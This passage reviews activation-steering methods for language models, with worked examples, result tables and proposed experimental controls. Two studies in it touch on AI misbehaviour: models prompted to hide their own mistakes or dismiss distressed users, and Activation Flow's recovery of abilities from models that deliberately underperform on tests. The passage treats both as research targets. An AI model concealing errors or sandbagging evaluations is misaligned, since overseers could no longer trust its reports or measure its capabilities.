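A method can also set a target only for the activation's component along the steering vector and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared two such methods with uniform steering. Both methods use the projection ρ, which is how far the activation lies along the vector, and a classifier's boundary m between good and bad examples.

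- Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC) adds the same vector to every token.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves each token below the boundary to a target s, using h ← h + (s − ρ)v̂. The target is the mean of the good examples plus α standard deviations.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) reflects each token below the boundary to the other side, using h ← h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂. With α = 1 the reflection is exact.

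Herbster and colleagues did not test a related method called capping. When an activation leaves a permitted range, capping moves it back only as far as the edge of that range.

To compare them, suppose the bad examples have a mean projection of 0 and the good ones 10, with the boundary at 5. The table shows where three tokens end up if SwFC adds 10, StTP has a target of 10, StMP uses α = 1 and capping sets a minimum of 5.

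| Starting projection | SwFC | StTP | StMP | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 19 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

SwFC pushes the token at 9, which needed no correction, far past the average good example. StTP is selective but abrupt. It moves a token at 4.9 to 10 and leaves one at 5.1 where it is. StMP and capping have no such jump. The methods also differ in total dose, with the three moves adding up to 30 for SwFC, 18 for StTP, 16 for StMP and 8 for capping.

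Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B malicious system prompts telling them to hide their own mistakes or to be dismissive of distressed users. They then used three methods to steer the models back towards honesty or compassion. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that best restored the trait while keeping at least 90% of the coherence of a model with a benign prompt. In Llama, all three methods raised honesty to about 62–77 out of 100 and compassion to about 71–78.

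The main differences were in side effects. On Llama, SwFC lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks (AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and MMLU), and small changes in its layer or strength made the results much worse. StMP preserved capabilities best. StTP did nearly as well, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, text unrelated to honesty fell near or below the boundary, so StTP kept moving tokens that needed no correction. StMP barely moves tokens just below the boundary, which probably explains why it did less harm.

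In conversations of five or ten turns, SwFC caused the most repetition and StMP the least. Coherence under SwFC also declined over the ten turns of the compassion test. This fits the earlier concern that steered tokens accumulate in the key-value cache, although the study did not examine the cache.

These results support steering only the tokens that need it. They do not show whether smoothness itself helps, because StMP and StTP differ in dose as well as in how abruptly they act at the boundary. On MASK, an honesty benchmark, StMP raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 75.5% and StTP raised it to 81.2%, so the gentler method is not always more effective.

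#### Rotation

Partial movement can also follow an angle. Halfway along a straight line between two activations of equal length at right angles, the length has dropped to 71% of the original. Rotation keeps it constant. Turning an activation h by an angle φ gives

h′ = ‖h‖ · (cos φ · ĥ + sin φ · û)

where ĥ is the activation scaled to length one and û is the direction, at right angles to it, that leads towards the target.

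*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* turns an activation by a total angle of T · s · g · θ₀. Here θ₀ is the starting angle between the activation and the steering axis, T is the overall strength, and s and g reduce the turn according to the token and the prompt. If T = 0.5, s = 0.8, g = 1 and θ₀ is 90 degrees, the activation turns by 36 degrees. The experimenter chooses how many small steps to divide the turn into. The method is gradual because it can turn the activation only partway, adjusts the turn to the token and prompt, and divides it into small steps, so we could not tell from a good result which of these mattered.

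Keeping the length of activations constant has no clear advantage in itself. Aparin and Gaintseva found that addition did less damage than rotation at the same final alignment. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, Spherical Steering, which rotates activations without changing their length, raised the overall AxBench score by less than 0.1.

### Setting the strength by need

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) can adjust the strength of almost any steering method. At each steered layer, a logistic regression estimates how much the activation a resembles those from unwanted text. The estimate, g, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the activation moves:

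a ← (1 − g)a + g · T(a)

If the underlying method adds λv, this becomes a + gλv. With λ = 2, a token with g = 0.9 receives 1.8v and one with g = 0.05 receives 0.1v.

To reduce toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the regression on just 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They used the average activation of each sentence because nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic. The table shows the toxicity of the models' responses, in percent, first with constant strength and then with DSAS. For each entry, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%.

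| Steering method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Added mean-difference vector | 13.7 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 14.2 → 9.8 |
| Added classifier direction (ITI) | 16.5 → 11.8 | 7.0 → 3.2 | 18.8 → 13.8 |
| Transport map (LinEAS) | 9.8 → 4.0 | 6.5 → 2.3 | 15.6 → 12.8 |

DSAS improved all nine results. It also gave a better trade-off across a range of strengths, so lowering the constant strength would not have matched it. But both limits come from tests on ordinary text, where g is usually low, so DSAS can use a much larger λ before it reaches them. DSAS is designed to allow this, but the limits don't measure whether text stays fluent on the toxic prompts, where the steering is strongest.

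The study also includes a rough comparison of graded control with CAST, an earlier method that turns steering either on or off. Under the same limits, toxicity was 11.5%, 14.1% and 11.1% with CAST, all higher than with DSAS and a mean-difference vector. But CAST also detects unwanted text differently, so a cleaner test would keep the DSAS regression and round g to 0 or 1.

The researchers had to add a penalty for changing neutral text to make the steering strength depend on how much each token needed it. When they trained the regression and the transport maps together only to make toxic activations resemble harmless ones, the strength g came out close to 1 for every token, which is ordinary steering.

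The researchers also tested DSAS on DMD2, a text-to-image model, by trying to blur pictures of a chosen object, such as a banana. A constant vector blurred every picture, while DSAS blurred mostly those containing the object, though the blur usually spread beyond it. DMD2 generates an image in a single denoising step, so this experiment can't show how intervention strength should vary over time.

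#### The smallest sufficient push

PIXEL, a method by Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PIXEL*, calculates each token's dose from geometry. It finds the smallest strength α for which the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the steering vector v is at least a chosen value s. Let a be the activation's component along v, B the length of the rest of the activation, and c the length of v. Adding αv changes a to a + αc but leaves B alone, so the condition is

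a + αc ≥ B · s/√(1 − s²)

and the smallest strength that satisfies it is

α = max(0, (B · s/√(1 − s²) − a)/c)

An activation that already points close enough to v gets no push. For the others, the smallest sufficient push can be very large. With s = 0.85, one of the two settings Yu and colleagues used, an activation of norm 100 at right angles to v needs a push of length 161. An activation of the same norm whose component along v is already 60 needs a push of length 69. As s approaches 1, the required push grows without limit.

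PIXEL then applies this push at a single token position, at or next to the end of the prompt, in one layer or several neighbouring layers. It is therefore as abrupt in time as a one-token prefix.

On TruthfulQA's single-answer questions, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 28.7% without steering and 46.3% with PIXEL. When Yu and colleagues replaced PIXEL's calculated strengths with a fixed strength of 1 at every position and layer, the model scored 35.2%. They tried no other value, so the comparison doesn't show how well a tuned constant would do. A better control would take the average strength PIXEL calculates and use it for every prompt at the same position.

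### Many small moves

Flow-based steering replaces the fixed vector with a velocity, which a network recalculates as the activation moves. FLAS, the method of Jin and colleagues, uses the rule

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · u(hₖ, kT/N, c)

Here u is the network that gives the velocity, c is a written description of the concept, N is the number of steps, and the flow time T sets the overall strength. For Gemma-2-2B, the network has 98 million parameters and was trained on about 16,000 concepts with flow times between 0.5 and 2.

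In a two-dimensional example, extra steps bring the activation closer to the correct endpoint. Suppose the velocity at (x, y) is (−y, x), which points along a circle around the origin. An activation that starts at (1, 0) and follows this velocity exactly for T = 1.57 travels a quarter of the way round the circle, to (0, 1). Ten steps of the rule end near (0.01, 1.13), fairly close to that point. One step covering the same total time ends at (1, 1.57), which is much further from the circle and less than two thirds of the way round to the correct direction.

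Jin and colleagues tested this on concepts that the network had not seen in training, with T fixed at 2:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AxBench score | 0.837 | 0.970 | 1.015 | 0.981 | 1.011 | 1.020 |

Intervening in two or three steps worked clearly better than intervening in one, but adding more steps did not reliably improve the results further. The paths were also curved. With ten steps, the early moves pointed in quite different directions from the late ones.

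But the test holds flow time equal, not the size of the edit. The velocity changes along the path, so three steps may move the activation a different distance than one step does. Jin and colleagues also did not tune T for the one-step version. Each step runs the network once, so three steps use three times the computation. They found that a larger network didn't help with three steps, but they did not try a larger network with one step.

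Even a one-step edit scored higher than an ordinary prompt (0.762) and much higher than a difference-of-means vector, which scored 0.178 on concepts it was built for. Most of the advantage over a fixed vector therefore comes from using a trained network to adapt the edit to the concept and the token, rather than from dividing the edit into steps.

#### Later layers receive only the endpoint

These small moves all take place at one layer, and the language model does no computation between them. The next layer receives only the final activation, so a single addition of the same total displacement would produce identical output. Many small moves can therefore help only by finding a better endpoint.

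*Activation Flow* computes a direction gradually but applies it abruptly. It aims to recover abilities from models that deliberately underperform on tests. Before generation begins, it solves a differential equation that gradually adjusts a shared vector to raise the scores of the right answers on labelled multiple-choice questions. The result is one fixed direction. It then sets the activation's coordinate along that direction to a target value in one move. With 40 labelled questions, average accuracy over six such models rose from 5% to 85% on new science questions, compared with 92% when the models were not underperforming.

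Stopping short of the calculated target worked better there than reaching it. To hit every target score exactly, the vector has to move a long way in directions that barely affect the scores. If moving one unit in some direction changes the scores by 0.01, a change of 1 takes 100 units. *Activation Flow* suggests that such directions are specific to the training questions. A version that kept only the five most influential directions beat the exact version in 16 of 18 comparisons.

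Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of many steps with one. They tested ODESteer, Zhao and colleagues' multi-step method, alongside StepODESteer, which builds the same field of directions but takes a single step. On Gemma-2-2B, neither raised the overall AxBench score by as much as 0.1, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the extra steps help when a method works well.

An endpoint that is better for familiar prompts may not suit unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues also tested FLAS on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Its gain in the target concept fell from 1.06 points in English to 0.47, while the gain from an ordinary prompt rose from 0.96 to 1.03. FLAS may have been at a disadvantage because they trained it on 500 concepts, far fewer than Jin and colleagues did.

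#### When the path does matter

The shape of the path matters if an experimenter wants to stop partway, because any point on it could then be the endpoint. In earlier experiments on days of the week, a straight line passed through regions with no natural activations. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to find better paths without labelling the examples. They trained an encoder to place two activations close together if they lead Llama-3.1-8B to similar answers. A straight line in the encoder's space then corresponds to a curved path through the activations.

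They tested it on arithmetic with days, months, letters and ages. At the end of the path, the target answer was 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as with the better of the alternative methods. Along the way, the outputs were more natural for days and months, by factors of 12 and 2.4, but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. A curved path can therefore be worse than a simpler one if the encoder hasn't captured the structure well.

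### Repairing a hard edit

An experimenter can also make an abrupt edit and then repair the result. This idea comes from SDEdit (Meng et al., 2022), an image-editing method that adds noise to an unrealistic image up to an intermediate level and then denoises it with a diffusion model. The noise hides the unnatural details, and the model replaces them with natural ones while keeping the content that survived the noise.

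*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* does the same with activations. The researchers trained a diffusion model, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), on a billion residual-stream activations from ordinary web text. It repairs a steered activation as follows:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Rescale the result, using the average and spread of natural activations, so that a typical activation has mean 0 and variance 1.
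3. Mix it with random noise ε: z = (1 − t)h + tε, with t = 0.5.
4. Denoise it in 20 steps from t = 0.5 to t = 0. A step from t to t′ is z ← z + (t′ − t) · u(z, t), where u is the diffusion model's estimate of the velocity.
5. Reverse the rescaling and pass the activation to the next layer.

The repair improved the trade-off between expressing a concept and staying fluent when steering with 500 sparse-autoencoder features, bringing out personas such as "evil", and making text positive. The gains were largest when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation. In one example, ordinary steering made Llama 8B repeat that it "was a very good student". With the repair and a stronger vector, it wrote about a little girl with a disability. Other repaired outputs were still poor. The evil-persona examples scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency with or without the repair.

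#### Could the repair erase the edit?

The forward-reverse experiment also adds noise and then denoises, to test whether a feature of an image survives. A steered concept can be lost in the same way, because if the noise hides it, the GLP may replace it with something more ordinary. A higher starting noise level lets the GLP correct the activation more but preserves less of the edit.

At t = 0.5, the noise in each rescaled coordinate is as large as the natural variation. An edit that moves the activation five standard deviations in some direction still stands out from the noise, but one that moves it half a standard deviation mostly does not. The repair is therefore more likely to erase a weak edit. It also helps a weak edit less, because there is less to correct.

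*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* does not measure how much of an edit the repair removes, but its examples offer weak evidence. At the same fluency, the positive-text example used a steering strength of 1.6 with the repair and 1.2 without it, and the evil persona example used 3.0 with it and 2.0 without. The repair may have allowed stronger steering without losing fluency, or it may have cancelled part of the steering. Either way, the overall trade-off between steering effect and fluency improved, so the repair did more than weaken the edit.

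It also changes activations that need no repair. Passing unsteered activations through the process raised the language model's loss by 0.05 for Llama 8B and by 0.09 for its instruction-tuned version. A sparse autoencoder raised the loss more, by about 0.2, but even the smaller increases are a reason to repair only tokens that have received a strong edit. Repairing fewer tokens also saves computation. The GLP for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters, so running it about 20 times for every token takes roughly eight times as much computation as running the language model.

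The repair works on one token at one layer, so it can't detect an activation that is normal by itself but doesn't fit the rest of the text, such as one that leads the model to refuse a harmless request.

### Smooth changes over time

When an intervention's strength follows a schedule, the model keeps computing as the strength changes, unlike when many small moves are made within a layer. Changing the strength smoothly could therefore matter in itself, but the evidence from earlier sections is mixed. Neither the smooth guidance weights of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues nor the decaying strengths of Zhu and Zhu consistently beat an abrupt switch, although smooth schedules did better in some other guidance tests.

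Most of these tests let the total dose vary. Jiang and Ma kept it equal, but this gave their on-off interval a higher peak than constant guidance. The interval's poor results at high weights may therefore come from the peak rather than the sudden switch.

### Gradualness, dose or a better target?

DSAS and the GLP both beat constant steering at every strength tested, so their advantage doesn't come simply from applying less of the same edit. The remaining explanations are that DSAS distributes the dose better and that the GLP ends at a better activation. Neither explanation requires the activation to move gradually.

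Different methods need different controls to separate these explanations. For DSAS, which sets strength by need, an experimenter could record the strength given to each token and then shuffle those strengths among the tokens. The total dose would stay the same, so any loss of control or fluency would show the value of choosing the right tokens.

For flow-based steering, the one-step version should use a network with as much computation as the multi-step one and make edits of the same average length. If it performs as well, the extra steps are unnecessary. Another control would average the multi-step method's total displacement over many tokens and add that fixed vector at every token. This would show how much of the gain depends on adapting the endpoint to each token.

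A comparison of gradual and abrupt schedules should match both total dose and average timing, because delivering the same dose earlier can change the result. Suppose steering starts at strength 1 and falls steadily to zero over 100 tokens. The total dose is about 50, and the average position, weighted by strength, is around token 33. Steering at strength 1 for 50 tokens and then stopping gives the same total but an average position of 25, so comparing these two schedules also tests the effect of steering earlier. Steering at strength 0.75 for 67 tokens and then stopping matches both the total and the timing. The peak strengths still differ, so the experimenter would have to repeat the comparison at several overall strengths, including low ones at which neither peak does much damage.

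The experimenter should also measure the dose during generation. Need-based methods respond to activations that earlier edits have already changed, and steered keys and values in the cache can add to the nominal dose. Recording the length of each edit relative to its activation, and the changes that reach later layers, would show whether two schedules with the same nominal dose also deliver the same actual dose.
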